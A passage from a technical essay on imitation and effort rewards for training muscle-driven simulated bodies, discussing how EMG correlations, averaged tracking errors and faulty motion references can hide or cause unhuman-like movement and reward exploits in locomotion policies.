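Training rewarded the match that the 0.97 measures, so the figure is not an independent test, as Wei and colleagues point out. It shows that the simulated body can walk this way with human-like activity in ten muscles. They could have rewarded the match in five of those muscles and tested it in the other five to find out whether the rest of the body became more human-like too.

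Wang and colleagues cite this paper and Li and colleagues' when they write that recent work could achieve accurate movement "and even muscle activation alignments". I think that is too generous for policies that had no EMG in their reward. A correlation of about 0.5 is a real resemblance, but much of the muscle activity still doesn't look human.

### What an effort penalty settles

An effort penalty is the usual way to choose among muscle patterns when there is no EMG to copy. The penalty in KINESIS is the sum of the activations plus the square root of the sum of their squares. It is $0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40$ for the relaxed leg in the example and $0.70 + 0.51 = 1.21$ for the tense leg, so training favours the relaxed leg.

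The penalty has a harder job when several muscles pull in the same direction. Suppose a joint needs 30 newton-metres, and at full activation a strong muscle could supply 60 and a weak one 30. The pattern with the lowest penalty depends on the formula:

| Penalty | Strong muscle | Weak muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sum of squares | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Sum of cubes | 0.37 | 0.26 |

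All three patterns produce the required torque without any opposing muscle. Computed muscle control uses squares, and Schumacher and colleagues used cubes for their walkers. Each formula gives a definite answer, but the recorded joint angles can't show which answer is closest to what people do.

Wei and colleagues' power penalty raised the average EMG correlation from 0.48 to 0.57, less than a fifth of the gain from the EMG reward. Among the ten muscles, the lowest correlation rose from 0.01 to 0.23, while the highest fell slightly. A different penalty might do better, but this one clearly didn't ensure human-like muscle use.

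One reason may be that people tense opposing muscles for safety in situations where a simulated body would gain nothing from it. Real nerve signals take time, and a tense joint resists a disturbance before any reflex can act. The policies in that study, however, sensed the body's state instantly and without noise.

### What the EMG comparisons can't detect

Eight muscles out of 416 is about 2% of the model, and ten out of 700 is about 1.4%. Skin electrodes also pick up deep muscles poorly, so a policy could match every recorded muscle and still use the deep hip muscles in a way no person does.

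The size of an EMG signal is also hard to interpret because it depends on the skin and the electrode's position. Researchers therefore usually divide each muscle's signal by a reference value. Li and colleagues normalised every muscle separately, which allows comparisons between people but removes most of the information about how hard a muscle was working.

The correlation between simulated muscle activity and human EMG doesn't change if the simulated activity is doubled or if a constant is added to it. Suppose the relaxed leg from the example kept both muscles at an extra 0.25 activation throughout the stride. If force is proportional to activation, each muscle would pull with another 500 newtons and the joint would carry another 1,000 newtons. The knee would move as before, and the correlation would be the same. Even a perfect correlation would therefore not rule out muscles that are tense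 all the time.

The rigid tendons in MyoSuite's models cause a different problem. In a real ankle, the Achilles tendon stretches and recoils, so the calf muscle changes length less than it would if the tendon were rigid. In the model, the muscle has to make the whole length change itself. Because the force a muscle can produce depends on its length and speed, the same activation then gives a different force, so a simulated body with human muscle activity may not be able to walk exactly like a human.

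Wei and colleagues saw a conflict of this kind. Their EMG reward could make tracking less accurate at related joints such as the ankle. They attribute this to the loose relationship between surface EMG and what muscles and tendons do. Rigid tendons could also contribute, since the study's simulation uses a version of the same physics engine as MyoSuite.

### Joint loads and competition entries

None of these EMG studies compared simulated joint compression with a measurement. Measuring it directly requires an artificial joint with sensors in it, which few people have. Joint torque is no substitute, because a relaxed knee and a tense one can have the same torque but very different loads. Li and colleagues advise checking simulated joint loads against independent measurements before clinical use.

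The contests didn't measure compression either. The 2024 joint "pain" criterion counted torque from bending a joint too far, so it would have been equal for the two knees. The 2025 effort criterion would have distinguished the two legs. Wang and colleagues define it as the average squared activation, which is 0.02 for the relaxed leg and 0.13 for the tense one. That average can't exceed 1, but they report an effort of 1.3174 for the winning soccer entry, so the published figure must be on a different scale.

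As far as the published accounts show, nobody has tested any of the competition entries described here against human EMG, joint torques or ground forces. The winning soccer player of 2025 comes closest because it was developed from KINESIS, but Simos and colleagues report EMG results only for the policy that imitated recordings. The team then trained the contest entry on targets, kicks and another policy's muscle commands, and any of these stages could have changed how it used its muscles. The team could have checked the player's steps towards the ball against the walking EMG it already had, but checking the kick would require EMG from people kicking.

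## Can an imitation reward be exploited too?

A simulated body can match a person's joint angles while using its muscles quite differently. An imitation reward is therefore also a proxy for human movement. It measures distance from a recording, which is much easier to compute than whether a movement is human. How a policy can go wrong under such a reward depends partly on whether the reward still includes the comparison with the recording at the end of training.

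### What each use of a recording rewards

Rane and Peng and colleagues both gave imitation a weight of 0.7 and the goal a weight of 0.3. Suppose both terms run from 0 to 1. Giving up an amount $x$ of the imitation term costs $0.7x$, and gaining an amount $y$ of the goal term adds $0.3y$. The exchange pays only if

$$0.3\,y > 0.7\,x, \quad \text{that is,} \quad y > 2.33\,x$$

The goal term can't rise by more than 1, so following a command can never make up for losing more than 0.43 of the imitation term. If no clip is close to the commanded movement, the policy that earns the most reward may be one that ignores the command.

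This could have happened in the 2018 contest. Two reductions in a row could lower the requested speed to 0.25 metres per second, while Rane's slowest clip showed a walk at 0.75. Rane's chapter gives no formula for the goal term, so take $\exp(-e^2)$ as an example, where $e$ is the speed error. A body that matches the clip is 0.5 metres per second too fast and scores 0.78. Slowing to the requested speed would add 0.22, which raises the total reward only if the imitation term falls by less than about 0.095. The clip advanced by one frame per timestep, so a body walking at a third of the clip's speed would soon be out of step with it, and the imitation term would probably fall by far more than that. Rane's policy did learn speeds beyond the range of his clips. Either his reward terms allowed more deviation from the clips than these do, or the final phase without imitation trained the policy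 to match the requested speed.

Small conflicts between reward terms usually end in a compromise. An exponential reward is almost flat near its peak, so a small departure barely lowers it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) proves that any steady incentive elsewhere in the reward, however weak, moves the best policy off such a peak. In the paper, a simulated humanoid with motors at its joints crept forward when it should have stood still, because drifting at 0.2 metres per second still earned 85% of the speed term. Adding a penalty proportional to the drift reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

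Imitation and goal terms conflict in the same way. If a clip shows walking at 1.25 metres per second, the commanded speed is 1.45, and both terms fall off equally fast as speed moves away from their targets, the total reward is highest at about 1.31, three tenths of the way from the clip's speed to the commanded speed.

A permanent imitation term therefore changes which policy is best. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy where the task reward put it. Imitation that the designers later remove, as Rane and Servette MyoClub did, also leaves only the task reward, but the last stage of training then starts from a human gait. Some invented scores show the difference:

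| Behaviour | Imitation term | Goal term | Permanent imitation (0.7 and 0.3) | Goal term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the clip, ignores the command | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Human gait, follows the command | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Odd gait, follows the command closely | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.96 |

A designer would want the middle row, but it doesn't score highest on either reward alone. It would score highest if the two were combined with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which may be one reason Rane found the balance so important. However, weights that suit one command may not suit the next.

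The last column applies both to shaping and to imitation that stops early. A policy that has already learned the human gait can gain only 0.06 by switching to the odd gait, so it may well keep the human one, but the reward does not prevent the switch.

Peng and colleagues tested a permanent imitation term on a humanoid that had to throw a ball at a target. With both the imitation and task rewards, it hit the target in 75% of 100 trials. With the task reward alone, it hit in 93%, but it did so by running towards the target with the ball, which the imitation term prevented.

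In their kicking task, training on the task reward alone produced a hit rate of 55%, compared with 99% when the imitation reward was included. Training on the task reward alone had missed a far better policy for the task. So an imitation reward can get in the way of one task and help the search for a good policy in another.

### How the failures differ

Imagining a perfect search helps diagnose why an imitating body moves badly. If the recording was good but a perfect search would still end in the same bad movement, the policy has exploited the reward. If a perfect search would find a better movement, the actual search failed. If even a perfect copy of the recording would be the wrong movement, the recording was the wrong target.

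The most detailed evidence from a competition entry is Rane's, and it shows no clear exploit of the imitation term. His policies without reference state initialisation (RSI) stood still because training failed to find the higher reward available from walking. The conflict over pelvis speed was a compromise between two reward terms. This is weak evidence that imitation is safe, because few entries used recordings and the contests ranked teams on other things. Teams would have had no reason to report a policy that copied badly but travelled far as a problem.

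The clearer cases come from research outside the contests.

### A backflip without the flip

Peng and colleagues tested what happened when they removed RSI or early termination from their 2018 method. They scored each policy by its average return, on a scale where 1 is the maximum:

| Movement | Full method | Without RSI | Without early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
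| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Without early termination, a body could fall over and mime the movement while lying on the floor. Peng and colleagues call this a local optimum. The acrobatic policies trained without early termination received less than half the reward of those trained with the full method, so training had failed to find the higher-reward behavior.

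The policy trained on the backflip without RSI is harder to classify. It made only a small backward hop and stayed upright, yet it scored 92% as much as the policy that learned the flip. Strictly speaking, the search failed, because a real flip scored higher. But a hop that scores 0.730 as a backflip also fits the definition of an exploit, and it would have been hard to detect from the score alone. Peng and colleagues noticed the problem by inspecting the movement.

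This is presumably partly because joint angles don't depend on which way up the body is. A body that bends its hips and knees at the right moments can match much of the recorded pose without leaving the ground for long.

Walking was barely affected, which is reassuring for locomotion contests. But the humanoid had motors at its joints, and Rane's muscle-driven body needed RSI even to learn to walk. Most of the figures come from a single training run, although Peng and colleagues say the behaviour was consistent across several runs.

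A similar shortcut appeared in 2026 in a muscle-driven body. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned MuscleMimic on single, very dynamic clips, they found it helpful to tighten the limit on how far the body could stray from the clip, to stop the policy from "exploiting loopholes that skip challenging maneuvers". They tightened the limit for the vertical jump to encourage the body to leave the floor.

A simulated body can skip a jump if the limit for ending an episode is too loose. A person who spends half a second in the air raises the pelvis by about 0.3 metres. If training ends an episode only when the pelvis is more than 0.5 metres from its target, the body can stay on the floor and the episode will continue. It loses some reward for half a second but avoids the risk of a bad landing. With a limit of 0.25 metres, staying on the floor ends the episode, and the body loses all the reward it could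 have earned after the jump.

A full jump would still score more, so a perfect search would find it. But the loose limit keeps the penalty small enough that a real search can settle on skipping the hardest second of the jump. Yet Li and colleagues found that loose limits worked better for general locomotion, when they trained one policy on hundreds of walking and running clips.

### Errors that averages hide

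Bora gives the most detailed recent account of a body that passed an imitation test without learning the movement. The humanoid was supposed to lift one leg and balance on the other. Its curriculum raised the lift height whenever the average tracking error was below 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees).

The body kept both feet on the ground. Its hip missed the target by 59 degrees, but the average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, so the curriculum moved on at every check. The average was over ten joints and the whole movement. A miss of 1.03 radians at one joint for about 30% of the time adds very little to it:

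$$\frac{1.03 \times 0.3}{10} \approx 0.03 \text{ radians}$$

If the other joints had been perfect, the hip could have been off by a full turn and still passed the test. Requiring the body not to fall didn't help either, because a body with both feet on the ground doesn't fall.

The policy passed this test by exploiting the average, and more training would not have changed that. To prevent this, Bora checks the largest error among the joints that are supposed to move, together with the physical result. In this case, the lifted foot had to carry less than 1 newton for part of the movement. An earlier measure, foot height, had reached 61 to 69% of its target during training because the random commands used for exploration tipped the foot onto its toe. When Bora ran the policy without random variation, it lifted nothing.

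The deeper fault in the leg lift was its reference, which Bora had written by hand. In the lifted pose, the body's centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot. Nobody can hold that pose without falling, so no reward for following the reference could have worked. Seven changes to the reward, starting poses and exploration all failed to make the trained policy stand on one leg. Tilting the supporting leg by 20 degrees in the reference brought the centre of mass to within 2 centimetres of the foot, and the body could then hold the other foot clear simply by following the reference.

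This evidence all comes from one author and one line of training, with motors instead of muscles. But averages work the same way regardless, and papers on muscle-driven imitation typically report average position or joint-angle errors.

A reward can also leave out part of the body. When Bora removed the penalty on waist rotation from a walking reward, the waist turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there. The total reward was higher than with the corrected policy, and the body fell less often. That reward had no imitation term for the waist, but a tracking reward that omitted part of the body could allow the same kind of drift.

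Designers of muscle-driven systems have anticipated that an imitation reward could be exploited. The 80-muscle version of KINESIS tracks only the pelvis, knees, ankles and toes, so a body could match every tracked point and still lean badly. *Reinforcement learning-based motion imitation for physiologically plausible musculoskeletal motor control* (Simos, Chiappa and Mathis, 2025) therefore adds a reward for keeping the pelvis upright. The designers wrote this rule themselves and did not use recordings of the upper body for it.

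### When the reward is a classifier

Adversarial imitation has no fixed formula to exploit, because the classifier keeps learning. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), a paper on legged robots, describes the aim as matching the overall distribution of the recorded movements.

One worry is that the policy will settle on a few of the recorded movements and drop the rest. Suppose the recordings are half walking and half turning, and the policy only walks. An ideal classifier estimates the probability that a piece of movement is recorded by comparing how common it is in the two sets. For walking, this gives

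$$D = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 1} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad r = -\log\left(1 - \frac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.41$$

A policy that walked and turned in the right proportions would make $D$ equal to one half everywhere and earn 0.69 per step. A policy that only walked would at first earn a very high reward for turning, because its earlier movements included no turns. So under an ideal classifier, collapsing onto walking would be a failure of search, since the policy can't collect the reward for turning until it produces something resembling a turn.

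A tracking reward can produce the same result in a different way. Peng and colleagues rewarded a body for matching whichever of several clips it was closest to. When the clips were as different as a front flip and a sideflip, the policy could end up imitating only some of them. A better search would not help, because the formula counts only the best match, so a policy that never attempts the sideflip loses nothing. If the designers wanted every movement, that is an exploit. Peng and colleagues got better results for such varied skills by training a separate policy for each and combining them.

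The classifier may also rely on an incidental difference between the recordings and the simulation. In *Exciting Action*, which trained a humanoid with 92 muscles, the classifier's input was 36 numbers, including the height of the centre of mass. If retargeting had left the recorded body 2 centimetres too high, the classifier could have separated the recordings from the simulation by height alone. The policy might then have received a higher reward for walking on tiptoe, which would match an error in the data.

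The study reports neither of these problems, but it does document an exploit of a bonus added alongside the imitation reward. Reinforcement learning often includes an entropy bonus, which rewards random commands so that the policy keeps exploring. The simulator clipped every muscle command to the range from 0 to 1, and the policy learned to centre its commands far outside that range. For example, if the commands average 5 and typically vary by 1, nearly all of them are above 1 and are clipped to full excitation. The policy still earns the bonus for randomness, even though the muscle receives the same command nearly every time.

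As a result, the muscles were almost always fully on or fully off. The body still walked stably and imitated the recordings reasonably well. The classifier received only the body's state, not the muscle commands, so it couldn't penalise this directly. As is generally the case with muscle redundancy, the imitation reward didn't determine which muscle commands were used, and the part of the training that did was faulty.

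Penalising commands outside the permitted range fixed much of the problem. This penalty, combined with a method that explores muscles in coordinated groups, produced a walk that closely followed the recordings. The best running policy was less accurate, running faster than the recorded person and completing more than one stride for each recorded stride. An ideal classifier would have detected this difference because its inputs included speed, so the mismatch probably resulted from a failed policy search.

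### Copying a faulty recording

A tracking reward favours copying measurement errors as well as the person's actual movement. Suppose a foot in the reference slides forward by 5 centimetres while it should be planted. Under the position term in KINESIS, a body that copies the slide earns the full reward. A body that keeps its foot planted has its ankle and toes 5 centimetres from the reference by the end of the slide, and earns only 0.37. A perfect search would therefore find the sliding motion, to the extent that friction allows it.

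Kong and Oishi (2026), in *Burden, Bounty, or Bliss?*, studied faulty references with a model that has 700 muscles. They note that movements reconstructed from video still contain sliding feet and badly timed contacts. Small, rapid errors are especially costly for muscles. An error that shakes a point back and forth by $A$ metres, $f$ times a second, requires an acceleration of

$$(2\pi f)^2 A$$

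Reproducing a 1-millimetre error that shakes 20 times per second requires an acceleration of about 16 metres per second squared, more than one and a half times gravity. Muscle force also lags behind the command, so by Kong and Oishi's estimate, reproducing a 20-hertz error takes about 15 times as much control effort with muscles as with motors. This probably keeps muscle-driven bodies from copying jitter, but it doesn't stop them from copying a slow error, such as a foot that slides throughout a step.

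To see how realistic the references were, they took 24 clips of people walking, jogging, squatting, jumping and balancing, and fitted them to the model with a method typically used for motor-driven humanoids. They then checked whether any permitted combination of muscle activations and ground forces could produce the movement in each frame exactly. This was possible for 0.34% of frames. In 1,030 frames, a foot that was supposed to be carrying weight wasn't near the ground.

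They then repaired the references by making small changes to the legs and shoulders, within strict limits on contact, speed and smoothness. This restored every missing foot contact. The share of exactly feasible frames rose only to 3.64%, but the typical unexplained force on the body, which weighed 590 newtons, fell from 327 to 110 newtons.

With the same learning algorithm, policies trained on the original references completed 87.5% of the clips at least once, and policies trained on the repaired references completed all of them. The average error at the joints fell from 95 to 57 millimetres. On six of the 24 original references, the policy either never learned the clip or lost most of its performance late in training.

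So a reference motion evidently doesn't have to be exactly feasible, since a close match is enough to earn a tracking reward. With the faulty references, the training itself went wrong. The study doesn't report bodies that learned to slide their feet, although the simple argument about tracking rewards would predict them. This may be because many of the errors were too large or too quick for muscles to follow.

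The problem was worse with references from ordinary video. On a 10.4-second tennis clip, the best policy trained on the original reference with the standard algorithm lasted 4.5 seconds. With the repaired reference, the best policy completed the clip. This matters for contest teams because the tool supplied for the 2025 soccer contest also worked from uploaded video.

### Whose walk should an amputee copy?

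Even a recording without measurement errors can be the wrong one to copy. Peng and colleagues trained a model of the Atlas robot to climb stairs using a recording of someone walking on flat ground. The model learned to climb, but awkwardly, and they suspected that the recording was partly the cause. Choosing a recording is harder for a body with a prosthesis, because the right movement is less obvious.

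Rane trained a body with a prosthetic right leg to copy a person with two intact legs. To move the same way, the body had to make up for the missing push at its right ankle somewhere else, such as at the hip.

A simple calculation shows why a lopsided gait might be more efficient. Suppose the two legs together must supply 1 unit of push, that effort rises with the square of each leg's share, and that a unit costs three times as much on the prosthetic side:

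$$\text{effort} = x^2 + 3y^2, \qquad x + y = 1$$

Here $x$ is the intact leg's share and $y$ the prosthetic leg's. Equal shares give an effort of $0.25 + 0.75 = 1$. The division with the least effort is 0.75 and 0.25, which gives $0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75$. In this example, requiring symmetry raises the effort by a third. With two equally capable legs, equal shares would take the least effort.

The numbers are invented, and only measurement can show how asymmetric a real amputee's most efficient gait is. But if it is asymmetric at all, a reward for copying a symmetric walker penalises that gait, and a better search would only make the copy more exact.

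For the 2018 contest, Kidziński and colleagues hoped for simulations that could predict how people adapt to a prosthesis. They pointed out that earlier studies couldn't predict this because they fixed the body's movement to experimental recordings, while an assistive device may greatly change how a person moves. A permanent imitation term imposes a softer version of the same constraint, so it fits poorly with the contest's purpose.

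They also gave an example of how hard such effects are to guess. One device reduced the force people's ankles had to produce during hopping, but the people used no less energy. Simulations traced this to the calf muscles, which were working at a less efficient length.

An alternative is to record people who use a prosthesis. *Simulation of Adaptive Running with Flexible Sports Prosthesis using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the standard tracking reward can produce walking, running and sprinting on a simulated body with a flexible sports prosthesis. A study of how a particular amputee moves with a particular device should use that person's own movement as the reference. Even then, retargeting methods built on average healthy bodies may smooth out the asymmetry in that movement.

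A recording of an amputee is much less useful for designing a new prosthesis, because nobody has walked on the new device yet. Copying the person's gait with the old device would again assume the gait that the simulation is meant to find. It is better to use recordings to teach the simulated body to walk and then remove the imitation term, so that effort and joint load can shape the gait. Rane did something similar in his thesis to reduce load on the knee.

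If a simulated amputee trained this way still walks symmetrically at the end, that could be because symmetry is efficient or because training never moved away from the symmetric gait it started with. Researchers could check by starting from several different gaits, including lopsided ones, and seeing whether training produces the same final gait each time.

A clinician might prefer a more even gait to a more efficient one, for example to spare the intact leg. An able-bodied recording could then be a sensible target, though the result shouldn't be taken as a prediction of how the patient will walk. The choice of target mattered less in the 2018 contest, because the score depended almost entirely on the velocity of the pelvis and Rane mainly needed a body that could walk.

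### Fewer ways to score well

None of these failures makes a velocity reward look safer. The strongest case for imitation is that a detailed reference leaves far fewer ways to score well. The 2018 velocity term compared two numbers at each step, and a body could match them by hopping, walking backwards or moving like a crab. The 80-muscle version of KINESIS compares the 3D positions of seven points, a total of 21 numbers, as well as their velocities.

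Under the contest's formula, NNAISENSE's hopping policy scored within 0.1% of the team's backward walker. If it held one ankle 30 centimetres from a recorded walker's, the position term in KINESIS's reward would be $\exp(-200 \times 0.3^2)$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, and the episode would already have ended at 15 centimetres. Policies can still exploit a tracking reward, for example by skipping a jump or leaning an untracked trunk, but these shortcuts tend to be smaller and closer to the recorded movement.

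Errors are also easier to find with an imitation reward, because the body's movement can be compared with a recording. Simos and colleagues tested their policy separately on each kind of movement. On unseen clips, it completed 98% of the running clips but only 77% of the U-turns, so a designer can see which movements need work. A velocity score doesn't show how the body moves, and a body that hops can still score 9,950 out of 10,000.

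The average position error in the same test was between 47 and 48 millimetres for every kind of movement, so it didn't reveal the problem with the U-turns. Completion rates, peak errors and foot contacts show more clearly when the policy has skipped a movement.

Tracking measures also can't detect a wrong target, since they all treat the reference as correct. A simulated amputee that copied an able-bodied walk perfectly would have zero tracking error.
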